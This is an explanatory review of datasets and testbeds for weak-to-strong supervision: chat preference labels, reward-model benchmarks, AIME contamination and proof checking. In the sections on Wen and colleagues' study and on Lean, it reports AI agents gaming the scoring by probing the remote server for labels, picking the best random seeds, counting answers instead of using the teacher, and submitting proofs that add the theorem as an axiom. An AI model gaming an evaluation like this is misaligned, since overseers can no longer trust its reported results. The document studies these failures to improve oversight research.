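Models that are about equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones can differ in how well they identify the error. On the hard science solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at the first task but worse at the second. A testbed with only right-or-wrong labels would have shown the three as about equal. Scores were lowest on arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which both models and programmers tended to accept.

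Experts can score low even when they find a real problem, because they lose credit if the answer key describes a different one. The 26% may partly reflect such disagreement. For the mathematics and science solutions, the team gave OpenAI's o3 the correct and flawed versions side by side and asked for the first error. On the hard science solutions, o3 agreed with the experts only 78.5% of the time, so there is some ambiguity about where an argument first goes wrong. Another Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched, which may favour certain ways of phrasing an error.

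The newest models in these tests date from spring 2025, and current ones have probably closed some of the remaining gaps. Researchers can still use the datasets to study oversight by choosing a weak model as the judge and a middling one as the system to supervise. A more lasting limitation is that many of the flaws are artificial, and a model trained to win debates or to deceive its supervisors might make quite different ones.

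### What model judges leave out

A human supervisor will often know the AI's answer and that the AI is usually right, whereas a model judge usually starts each question with no experience of the system it is judging. Recchia and colleagues designed their two studies of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, around the human supervisor's situation.

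In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This made no significant difference overall (73% against 69%), but in an exploratory analysis it did help when the model was wrong.

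The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to check. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have found support for some of its claims and taken this as support for its conclusion.

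Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing an AI answer lowered accuracy, but the spread in scores does show that accuracy depends heavily on the judge.

Pay and instructions may matter too. Among the first 67 freelancers, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in a second, smaller group, after the researchers revised the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer. Experiments with model judges have no direct equivalent of this effect.

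Khan and colleagues found that model judges were overconfident, whereas people judging the same debates were underconfident. The model judges also preferred longer arguments even when these were worse, though strict word limits reduced this preference. People are vulnerable to style too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) introduced rhetorical strategies into debates with known answers to test whether they gave one side an advantage with human judges, and concluded that cognitive biases compromise the method.

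The results of Recchia and colleagues also set a harder standard for debate than the consultant who is wrong half the time. Debate would have to help human judges more than consulting a leading model that argues for its preferred answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had done this.

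## Chat preference: choosing the better of two replies

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic trained strong students on a weak teacher's labels for three yes-or-no tasks: choosing the better of two chat replies, checking mathematical solutions and checking programs. AI agents then looked for better training methods. They ran their main search on the chat task because the researchers thought it was the hardest to game. Its training labels are also the least certain of the three, since they record which reply people preferred.

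### The set-up shared by all three tasks

The teacher is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student is Qwen3-4B-Base. Both models are openly available and small enough for quick experiments, but they are far apart in ability. Unlike in OpenAI's study, the student is also from a newer generation than the teacher, so the gap in ability doesn't come from size alone.

Each task has separate training splits for the teacher and the student, and both an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution test.

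| Task | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

For comparison, the team tuned four published methods by hand:

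- plain training on the teacher's labels
- training only on the labels the teacher is confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the strong model's own answers
- critic training, in which the strong model learns to write critiques that help the teacher judge

They also prompted the strong model without training it, as a baseline with no supervision, using a prompt that Anthropic had carefully optimised for its own base models. Most of the baselines had a PGR of around 0.2. On the chat task, two researchers spent seven days tuning and reached 0.23 at best, counting both test splits.

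The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and shared findings and code with the others. According to Anthropic, each agent got a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start, such as reweighting the training data. The team removed the ground truth for both training and test data from the sandboxes and kept it on a remote server. An agent could submit predictions as often as it liked and got back a PGR each time. On the chat task, the agents eventually reached a PGR of 0.97.

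### How people labelled the training pairs

Nvidia, the chip maker, built both HelpSteer datasets to train reward models and released them openly. The earlier one, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), draws more than 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. Two different sources answered each prompt. Most of the replies came from several generations of Nvidia's models, and about 6% came from people. The labellers were about 1,000 English speakers in the United States, hired through Scale AI. They were not expected to know programming or other languages, so the team removed prompts that involved either.

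At least three labellers scored each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people scored the reply. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two scored replies each. *Steerable Pluralism (2025)* reproduces one of these pairs, in which the user asked for a limerick. The reply that contained a limerick scored higher on several attributes.

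Scores don't always produce a winner, because both replies can get a 3 for helpfulness. The labellers had therefore also compared the two replies directly, and Nvidia published these choices later in 2024. As Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, explain, the labellers could not declare a tie, which was meant to make them look harder for differences. They could call either reply slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as too bad to compare. The three strengths count as 1, 2 and 3 points, with a minus sign if the first reply is the better one. The team then combined the choices for each pair:

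1. Keep the three choices that are closest together, and discard the pair if they span more than two points.
2. Average the three and round to a whole number.
3. Discard the pair for training if the result is 0.

If four labellers choose −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three scores are −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the pair is removed. If three labellers choose −1, −1 and 1, the average is −1/3, which rounds to 0, so the pair is also removed, even though two of the three preferred the first reply. The first step removed about 10% of the pairs and the last step removed 22% of the rest, leaving 7,118.

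*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used much the same procedure on a larger scale. Its 40,476 pairs of replies were written by 17 models and judged by over 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. The dataset adds science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Labellers needed a relevant degree for the science pairs, software work experience for the programming pairs, and fluency for the other languages. They could search the internet but not consult a language model.

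All three papers measure agreement between labellers with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The weighting makes large disagreements count much more than small ones. For the direct choices in HelpSteer2, kappa was 0.489 at first. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept the closest three choices and discarded the widely split pairs, and to 0.878 without the pairs that averaged 0. HelpSteer3 reached 0.890 after similar filtering.

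The 0.489 is a better guide than the higher figures to how much two people agree about chat replies in general. The higher figures were calculated after filtering had removed disagreement, which would raise kappa even if every labeller were equally careful. Some of the discarded choices were surely careless, but the HelpSteer2 team acknowledges that people may also differ because of taste.

### What the label means, and what noise does to the ceiling

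The ground truth for a HelpSteer pair is thus the combined choice of a few people following Nvidia's guidelines. The guidelines for the direct choices in HelpSteer2 put following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Other people with other guidelines could choose differently without making a mistake.

The programming pairs in HelpSteer3 suggest that labelling guidelines matter. Labellers had to consider whether a program worked, had enough comments and followed good coding style. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on these pairs alone and another on the science pairs alone. On the programming questions in RM-Bench, where only correctness counts, the model trained on programming scored 65.5% and the one trained on science scored 68.5%. The team suspects that the emphasis on style explains the lower score.

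Some labels will also be wrong by the guidelines' own standard, and this limits how high any model can score. Suppose that a fraction ε of the test labels are wrong at random, and that a model really judges a fraction *a* of the pairs correctly. Its measured accuracy will be

*a*(1 − ε) + (1 − *a*)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)*a*,

because it matches the label either when both are right or when both are wrong. With a tenth of the labels wrong, a perfect judge would score 90%. A teacher, student and ceiling model with true accuracies of 60%, 66% and 80% would score 58%, 62.8% and 74%. The gap between teacher and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the PGR is still 0.30, since the student's gain shrinks in the same proportion.

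The PGR becomes less precise as the gap between the teacher and the ceiling shrinks. On 1,000 test pairs, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, with or without noisy labels. An error that large in the student's score changes the PGR by less than 0.1 if the gap is 20 points, but by about 0.6 if it is 2.4 points. Le and colleagues found a gap that small in one set of nine comparisons on preference data, where strong models trained on ground-truth labels scored only 61% to 79% and the weak teachers were 2.4 to 9.6 points behind. Noisy labels are one possible reason for such low ceilings, but the pairs may also just be hard.

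The ceiling model can average out random errors in its training labels over thousands of examples, but it will tend to learn any consistent habit of the labellers, such as favouring replies with headings. This habit raises its score on the in-distribution test, because the same people labelled that test. On other data the habit may lower its score, and a student that never learned it could score higher.

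Discarding disputed pairs makes the labels cleaner and probably raises the ceiling. It also makes the task less realistic, because a supervisor still has to decide cases where people disagree.

### RM-Bench and RewardBench 2

The out-of-distribution data changes both the source of the questions and the meaning of the label. In RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, the better reply is mostly the one without a definite fault, such as a factual error or a broken instruction. A student that has learned the preferences of Nvidia's labellers must therefore apply them to pairs labelled mostly by correctness.

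Researchers designed both datasets in response to weaknesses in earlier tests of reward models. In RewardBench, the most popular of these tests, a reward model could pick the right reply to a mathematics question by its formatting. According to Wang and colleagues, the right replies gave the answer in a box, while the wrong ones gave it after a heading. The best models were also scoring above 95% on RewardBench. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *RM-Bench* that test makers often took the better reply from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style.

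RM-Bench therefore uses GPT-4o to write both replies in most pairs. For chat questions, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into a good reply, and people checked that the good reply was correct and that the other contained the error. For mathematics and programming, RM-Bench pairs one right and one wrong answer from many samples, using answer keys and software tests to tell them apart. The safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a request is harmful and a real answer when it only sounds harmful, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. For the harmful requests, a model without safety training wrote the bad replies.

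One chat question is about Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment. The table summarises three replies and gives the score an existing reward model assigned to each.

| Reply, in summary | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The cat illustrates quantum superposition and is both alive and dead until somebody looks | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same, but with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
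| The wrong reply, plus a remark about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is | No | 4.66 |

Superposition means a single object is in two states at once, while entanglement links separate particles, so changing that one word makes the reply wrong. The reward model's scores, converted to probabilities with the usual formula, gave the correct reply only a 50.2% chance of being better than the short wrong one, and gave the longer wrong reply a 54.5% chance of being better than the correct one.

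Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also chose to test correctness in *RewardBench 2*, because they consider preferences subjective. About 70% of their 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so a model is less likely to have seen them. The team decided the labels differently in each of six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad replies | How the team settled the labels |
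|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models judged each reply, and the team kept only verdicts on which they agreed |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | The answer is wrong | A majority vote among answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should not | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then a manual check |
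| Focus | 495 | They stray from the question | The bad replies answered a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong where many answers would be right | A manual check |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one good reply and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. A two-answer task has to split these sets into pairs, which makes them easier. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that is right on 80% of pairs would find the good reply among all four only about half the time. Ties questions need particular care because a pair with two correct answers has no right label. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow.

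A high score on either dataset doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be good for training. Liu and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RM-Bench with the performance of language models trained using those reward models, and found a correlation of 0.55 (*p* = 0.07). That is higher than the 0.21 they found for RewardBench, but it comes from only four reward models. Malik and colleagues found that even a high-scoring reward model can work poorly if it was built on a model from a different family than the one it is training.

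### Length, formatting and position

A judge can use length as a shortcut if picking the longer reply predicts people's choices. This shortcut would help very little in HelpSteer2, where the correlation between a reply's length and its helpfulness score is 0.08, compared with 0.20 in Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset. A reward model can still give length too much weight, and RM-Bench is designed to detect this.

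Liu and colleagues produced three versions of every reply: a short one, a long one in plain text, and a long one with formatting such as headings and bold type. They then compared each version of the correct reply with each version of the wrong one.

| | Wrong reply: short | Wrong reply: long | Wrong reply: long and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct reply: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
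| **Correct reply: long** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct reply: long and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct reply is more elaborate than the wrong one in the easy comparisons, equally elaborate in the normal ones and less elaborate in the hard ones. A judge that always picked the more elaborate reply, and guessed when the two were equally elaborate, would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. If all nine comparisons count equally, its average would be 50%, no better than guessing.

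Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model in the original tests, scored below 50% on the hard comparisons, with 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. By 2025 Wang and colleagues had trained much better reward models on Nvidia's data.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, best on RM-Bench in 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Trained on the direct choices in HelpSteer2 | 91.0% | 82.1% | 64.5% |
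| Trained on the English pairs in HelpSteer3 | 92.1% | 85.7% | 71.1% |
| Trained on the other languages in HelpSteer3 | 86.5% | 85.4% | 80.0% |

The last two models do about equally well when the styles match, so they differ mainly in how much style affects their choices. The model trained on English pairs chose the correct reply 84.6% of the time when both replies were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong reply was longer. For the model trained on the other languages, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Formatting had a smaller effect on both. These models have 70 billion parameters, far more than the student in the Anthropic study, so size alone does not remove the problem.

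A judge is sometimes right to consider style. The HelpSteer2 guidelines told labellers to prefer the better-formatted reply if the user hadn't asked for a particular format, and the HelpSteer3 guidelines told them to lean towards the shorter reply if the two seemed tied. A judge that uses style to settle close cases is doing what the labellers were told to do, but it goes wrong when it lets style outweigh a factual error. RM-Bench covers only two aspects of style, length and formatting. Liu and colleagues mention a reward model that strongly preferred code without an explanation, and suspect that phrases such as "think step by step" may also earn undeserved points.

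A reply's position can also be a clue to which one labellers preferred. In HelpSteer2, they preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, with no clear winner in the rest. If the replies were kept in their original order, a model that always chose the second would be right on about 53% of the pairs with a clear winner. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second replies, or that the reply labellers read last made a stronger impression. They consider the effect small compared with the position bias of language model judges.

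Researchers can detect position bias by showing a model each pair twice, with the replies swapped. Suppose the model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, and reply B a 50% chance when B comes first. These figures add up to 130%, rather than the 100% expected without position bias, so the model favours whichever reply comes first. Averaging its two estimates for A, 80% and 50%, cancels the advantage of going first and gives 65%.

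The swap test, which checks whether a judge gives the same verdict when the two replies change places, needs no correct answers, so people could use it on a system whose work they cannot judge. In Wen and colleagues' study, one of the best methods the agents found rewarded the student for being confident and giving the same verdict in both orders, and it averaged the two orders at test time. But a consistent judge may still be wrong, since one that always prefers the longer reply passes the swap test perfectly. Reward models that score each reply separately have no position bias, but results on RM-Bench show that they can still be strongly biased towards length.

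### Why the agents searched on the chat task

Wen and colleagues tried to remove exploitable patterns from all three tasks, but in mathematics and code the agents still found several ways to get the labels without using the teacher or the student's abilities. The team therefore reserved those two tasks for testing whether methods discovered on chat would work elsewhere. The most obvious tricks, running the programs and counting the answers, have no direct counterpart in HelpSteer, because neither reveals which of two replies a group of labellers preferred.

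Two pieces of evidence support the team's judgment. The dataset-specific tricks the team describes all come from mathematics and code. The agents' best method from the chat task also beat the human-tuned baselines on the other two tasks, which would be surprising if the method relied on a quirk of chat data.

The evidence is still fairly weak, partly because the researchers had predicted none of the tricks that the agents did find. On the code task, agents grouped programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Chat data may contain similar clues. The two replies in a HelpSteer pair come from different sources, so an agent that recognised the stronger model's writing would have a hint about which reply people preferred. RM-Bench mostly rules this out by using one model for both replies. However, more than half of its prompts are mathematics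 or programming questions, and a program can check some of the instructions in RewardBench 2, so an agent could work out some labels in the published datasets directly.

The remote server was a weakness on every task. An agent could change its answer to one test question, see whether the PGR went up or down, and so learn the label. It could also train the same model with many random seeds (the numbers that set the random parts of training) and keep whichever scored best. Both tricks work on any yes-or-no task, including chat. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up on other alignment problems, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had the agents submit trained models instead of predictions, never showed them the test examples, and hid one benchmark from them entirely.

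## Mathematics: judging whether a solution is correct

In the mathematics task, the student reads a problem and a worked solution and decides whether the solution is correct. Every problem has a known answer, unlike in the chat task, where the labels record what a few people preferred. Known answers make the labels easy to produce, but they also let Wen and colleagues' agents game the task by counting answers.

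### From problems to labelled solutions

The training problems come from DAPO-Math-17K, a public set of about 17,000 problems, and the out-of-distribution problems come from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both sources supply problems and answers, so researchers have to add the solutions. The usual procedure is:

1. Have language models write several solutions to each problem.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution.
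3. Label the solution correct if its answer matches the known one, and incorrect otherwise.

Wen and colleagues' write-up only implies this kind of labelling. It doesn't give the number of solutions per problem or name the models that wrote them, though both affect how well counting works.

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University built DAPO-Math-17K, a set of math problems from the web and competition sites, to train models to solve problems (*DAPO*, 2025). They rewarded a model whenever its answer matched the known one, because models trained against a learned reward model tend to game it. Many of the original answers were formulas, which a program can't compare reliably, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the questions to have whole-number answers.

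In one example from *DAPO*, *x* and *y* satisfy *x*² + *y*² − 22*x* − 16*y* + 113 = 0, and the task is to find the smallest possible *x*. The paper lists the original answer as 11 − 2√6. The rewritten question gives the answer's form as *k* − *m*√*n*, and the new task is to find *k* + *m* + *n*, which is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

The listed original answer is wrong. Completing the squares gives (*x* − 11)² + (*y* − 8)² = 72, a circle of radius 6√2, so the smallest *x* is 11 − 6√2. The rewritten answer is still 11 + 6 + 2 = 19, so a solution that makes this mistake would get the label "correct".

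A correct solution can also be labelled "incorrect". The rewritten question doesn't ask for the square root in its simplest form, so 11 − √72 also fits, with *k* = 11, *m* = 1 and *n* = 72. A solution that answers 84 finds the right *x* and follows the question as worded, but it would get the label "incorrect". One example can't show how common such problems are, but the DAPO team found the rewritten questions satisfactory "in most cases".

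*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) points out that the released file also repeats its questions many times for compatibility with older training software. Splitting the file into training and test sets without first removing the copies will put the same problems in both.

### What changes on the AIME problems

Each year's AIME has two sessions of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to *SOD* (2026). The 2024 and 2025 competitions together provide 60 problems.

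The problems change from a large mixed collection, partly reworded by a model, to the original problems of one demanding competition. A model that does well on one set may not do well on the other. When the DAPO team trained a model to solve problems, the model's final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with its accuracy on the validation set.

However, the answer format hardly changes, because the DAPO team modelled it on the AIME. The out-of-distribution test can show whether a judge works on unfamiliar problems, but it can't expose a method that relies on comparing whole-number answers.

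Sixty problems is also a small test. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that random seeds and sampling settings alone can move a model's AIME score by 3 to 5 percentage points. Adding more solutions per problem makes the test larger, but solutions to the same problem tend to be similarly hard to judge, so they add less information than the same number of solutions to new problems would.

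### Whether the student had seen the problems

A student that has memorised a problem's answer can judge any solution by comparing final answers. Wen and colleagues say they made sure that their datasets could not be solved from memorised pretraining data alone. Two outside audits tested their student, Qwen3-4B-Base, for signs of memorisation.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of each problem and checked whether the models continued it word for word. Tu and colleagues used the same test. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen3-4B-Base completed exactly.

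| | First 80% shown | First 60% shown | First 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues | 43% | 17% | 17% |
| AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues | 43% | 30% | 27% |
| AIME 2025, both audits | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The last fifth of a problem is sometimes easy to guess. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another company, completed 13% of the 2024 problems and 10% of the 2025 problems when given the first 80% of the text, but none when given less. Qwen's 10% on AIME 2025 is therefore probably guesswork. A model is very unlikely to reproduce the last 60% of a competition problem word for word unless it has seen the text, so the student had almost certainly seen some of the 2024 problems.

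Qwen3-4B-Base seems to remember few of the AIME answers. Given only the first 40% of each problem, it reached the right answer in 6.9% of attempts on the 2024 problems, or about two problems out of 30, and in none on the 2025 problems. Even with the full text, it succeeded in only 12.5% of attempts on the 2024 problems and 8.5% on the 2025 problems. This supports Wen and colleagues' assurance, at least for the AIME problems. But Tu and colleagues warn that this partial-problem test can miss overlap in meaning, such as when the model has seen a reworded version of a problem. AIME 2025 took place shortly before the release of Qwen3, so its date alone doesn't rule out exposure.

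Other evidence casts doubt on the 2024 problems. *MathArena* (2025), which tested over 50 models on recent competitions, found that many did suspiciously well on AIME 2024 compared with AIME 2025, often by 10% to 20%. *Seirênes* (2026) raises the possibility that AIME 2024 overlaps with the public collections behind DAPO-Math-17K, in which case some test problems could also be in the training set.

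The choice of AIME year can change which method scores highest. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) tested training a stronger model on a weaker model's wrong drafts. The resulting model outscored the other trained models on AIME 2025 and 2026. On AIME 2024, ordinary training without drafts did better, solving 73% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, against 68%. The study left 2024 out of its main claim because its models might have seen those problems during training. Contamination may not explain the reversal, but a single PGR calculated across years could hide a reversal like this.

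Memorised problems can make a useless training signal look good. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy still rose on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could complete the rest for more than half of that set. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. Wu and colleagues think the random rewards merely helped the model retrieve memorised answers. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a student might likewise improve when trained on a teacher's labels that contain no information. Researchers could check for this by training another student with the same labels shuffled across problems.

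### Counting answers

The agents' shortcut is to mark a solution correct if it gives the most common answer to its problem, and incorrect otherwise. For example, if five of a problem's eight solutions share an answer, the agents mark those five correct and the other three incorrect.

| | The common answer is right | The common answer is wrong, and two of the others are right |
|---|---|---|
| Five solutions with the common answer, marked correct | 5 labelled correctly | 0 labelled correctly |
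| Three other solutions, marked incorrect | 3 labelled correctly | 1 labelled correctly |
| Total | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

If every problem followed one of these two patterns, and the common answer were right on 90% of them, the overall accuracy would be

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 12.5% = 91.25%.

Counting achieves this without anyone reading a solution and without using the weak teacher. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, as in the earlier example, the PGR would be 1.56. The score can exceed the ceiling because the ceiling model judges one solution at a time, whereas counting compares all eight. So a PGR well above 1 is a reason to look closely at how a method works.

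Treating the most common answer as correct can work even when most solutions are wrong. If three of eight solutions give the right answer and the other five give five different answers, this method labels all eight correctly. Whole-number answers help because a program can immediately check whether two of them match. The AIME also has 1,000 possible answers, so solvers who make different mistakes will rarely agree by chance.

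Choosing the most common answer fails when solvers make the same mistake, or when they are so weak that right answers are rare. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger relative of the student, solved only 7% of the 60 AIME problems on a single attempt. Stronger models agree on the right answer much more often, with some exceptions. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) reports 780 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro at each AIME 2025 problem. The model did well on many problems but solved a few only occasionally, and on problems like these the most common answer could easily be wrong.

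If counting was one of the shortcuts that also worked on the out-of-distribution test, the most common answer must usually have been right on AIME as well. That would mean the models that wrote the solutions were much better at mathematics than the student.

### Is this cheating?

One agent skipped the teacher and told the student always to choose the most common answer. Anthropic's researchers treated this as cheating and disqualified the entry.

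There is a reasonable case for the agent's approach. Using agreement between samples is a standard way to improve a model's answers, and Wu and colleagues cite training methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. The RewardBench 2 team used a majority vote as the first step in labelling its mathematics questions. Counting matching answers requires no ground truth, so a person could do it for problems that nobody knows how to solve. Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed a wider range of methods than the original OpenAI study, including ones that don't depend on the student generalising from the teacher's labels.

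The argument against counting answers is that the testbed is meant to measure how well people can draw out a strong model's abilities with weak supervision. A spreadsheet could count the answers as well as the student, so the resulting score is not evidence about either model. Counting would also fail in the situations that most worry oversight researchers. Copies of one advanced system might all make the same subtle mistake, and an essay or a safety argument has no final number to count.

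Whether voting is acceptable depends on who wrote the solutions. Few researchers would object if the student solved each problem eight times and took a vote, because this uses the student's own ability. On this testbed, the votes would come from the models that wrote the test items, which adds information from outside the experiment. Voting on the student's own solutions would be much less useful on AIME, since the student solves so few of the problems. Disqualifying the entry was therefore right, even though a real supervisor with eight independent solutions would be foolish to ignore that seven of them agreed.

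Whether the agent meant to cheat is a separate question. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about agent-run research at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheat brazenly, but also that scores often fail to capture the spirit of a task and that models often misunderstand what researchers wanted. An agent told only to raise PGR might not realise that it was supposed to involve the teacher.

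### Possible repairs

Even with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, picking the most common answer will often give the right one, because the right solutions all share one answer while the wrong ones may have several. The table shows how well this method would do on different sets of solutions, with ties broken at random.

| Solutions kept for each problem | Accuracy of counting |
|---|---|
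| Four right, four wrong with different answers | 100% |
| Four right, four wrong with the same answer | 50% |
| One right, one wrong | 50% |
| Only one, right for half of the problems | 50% |

The simplest fix is to keep one solution per problem, but that would leave only 60 AIME items. For a judge with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, too large to tell most methods apart. Keeping one right and one wrong solution per problem doubles the number of items. A judge could then exploit knowing that exactly one of each pair is right, though it would still have to work out which.

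A more thorough fix would balance the labels within each group of solutions that share an answer, so that the answer doesn't predict the label. Labeling solutions by their final answers can't produce such data, because solutions to the same problem that share an answer all get the same label. Researchers would need solutions that reach the right answer by valid and by invalid reasoning, and someone would have to check the reasoning.

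None of these changes would stop an agent from solving the problems itself and comparing answers. Researchers could require agents to submit a trained student that sees one solution at a time, similar to Chen, Wen and Kirchner's follow-up study. This would prevent counting across the test set, but an agent could still use counting to relabel the training data.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

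Checking the final answer is a convenient way to judge a solution, but an invalid argument can reach the right number. In Wu and colleagues' audit, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered one AIME 2025 problem after seeing only the first 40% of its text. The researchers confirmed that the model's reasoning was faulty and that it reached the answer by accident. Labelling by final answer would mark such a solution correct and penalize a judge that rejected it for its faulty reasoning.

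Some researchers therefore use a stricter score. The usual score, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts has the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* uses CoT-Pass@*k*, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. Tu and colleagues note that the choice of score can affect conclusions, because training that brings small gains on the usual score often brings larger gains when the reasoning must also be correct.

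But the stricter score requires a judge of reasoning, and this testbed is meant to help develop such judges. The study used a language model to check the reasoning, which sometimes gave different verdicts on the same solution. The researchers ran the model several times on each solution and checked the harder cases by hand.

### Datasets with marked steps and proofs

Other datasets take their labels from people who have read the reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by language models, mostly to competition problems. Three experts checked each solution and either marked the first wrong step or confirmed that there was none. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more experts and kept the solution only if three gave the same verdict.

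The mathematics solutions in *FindTheFlaws* contain errors that GPT-4 deliberately inserted, whereas the errors in *ProcessBench* are ones that models made while trying to solve the problem. *ProcessBench* also includes solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and these are more common on harder problems.

A model under test must name the first wrong step or accept the whole solution. Its score combines its accuracy *a* on flawed solutions and *b* on correct ones:

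2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A model that accepts everything has *a* = 0 and scores 0, however many of the solutions are correct. When the dataset came out, GPT-4o scored about 62%, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored about 88%. Both models are now old, but the dataset, like *FindTheFlaws*, can still test weaker models.

Marking the first wrong step works well for a calculation. A proof can also fail because it skips a case or assumes what it should show, and there may be no single wrong line. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people judge more than 5,000 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at predicting these verdicts, agreed with them about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for human judges. The team also found that models differ greatly in how often a right final answer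 comes with a valid proof, so labelling solutions by their final answer is less reliable for some models than for others.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind released 1,000 proofs that experts had marked on the seven-point scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad. To turn these into a yes-or-no task, researchers would have to decide whether a six-point proof, which has a small gap, counts as correct. They could also leave out proofs with middle marks, but this would remove many of the cases that are hardest to judge.

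Counting final answers can't predict whether a proof is labelled correct, because every proof of a theorem ends with the same statement. A judge could still learn to recognise a stronger model's style, as it could with chat replies. Expert marking is also slow, so proof datasets are much smaller than DAPO-Math-17K.

### What proof checkers can label

A formal proof checker such as Lean could supply many more labels without expert markers. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, each step follows from the stated assumptions and the rules of logic, however long or strange the argument is.

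Labelling a proof correct still takes more than running Lean on it. A submitted file might add the theorem as an axiom, which makes the proof trivial. It might also alter the environment Lean runs in, or exploit a bug in one of the commands that build proofs. *SafeVerify* guards against such tricks by comparing the submitted file with a specification of what it was supposed to prove.

Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. If someone leaves out a condition when translating the problem, Lean may accept a proof of an easier theorem. If Lean rejects a proof, the idea behind it may still be sound, because the writer may only have left out a detail that any mathematician could fill in. A "correct" label based on Lean accepting a proof is therefore much more reliable than an "incorrect" label based on Lean rejecting one.

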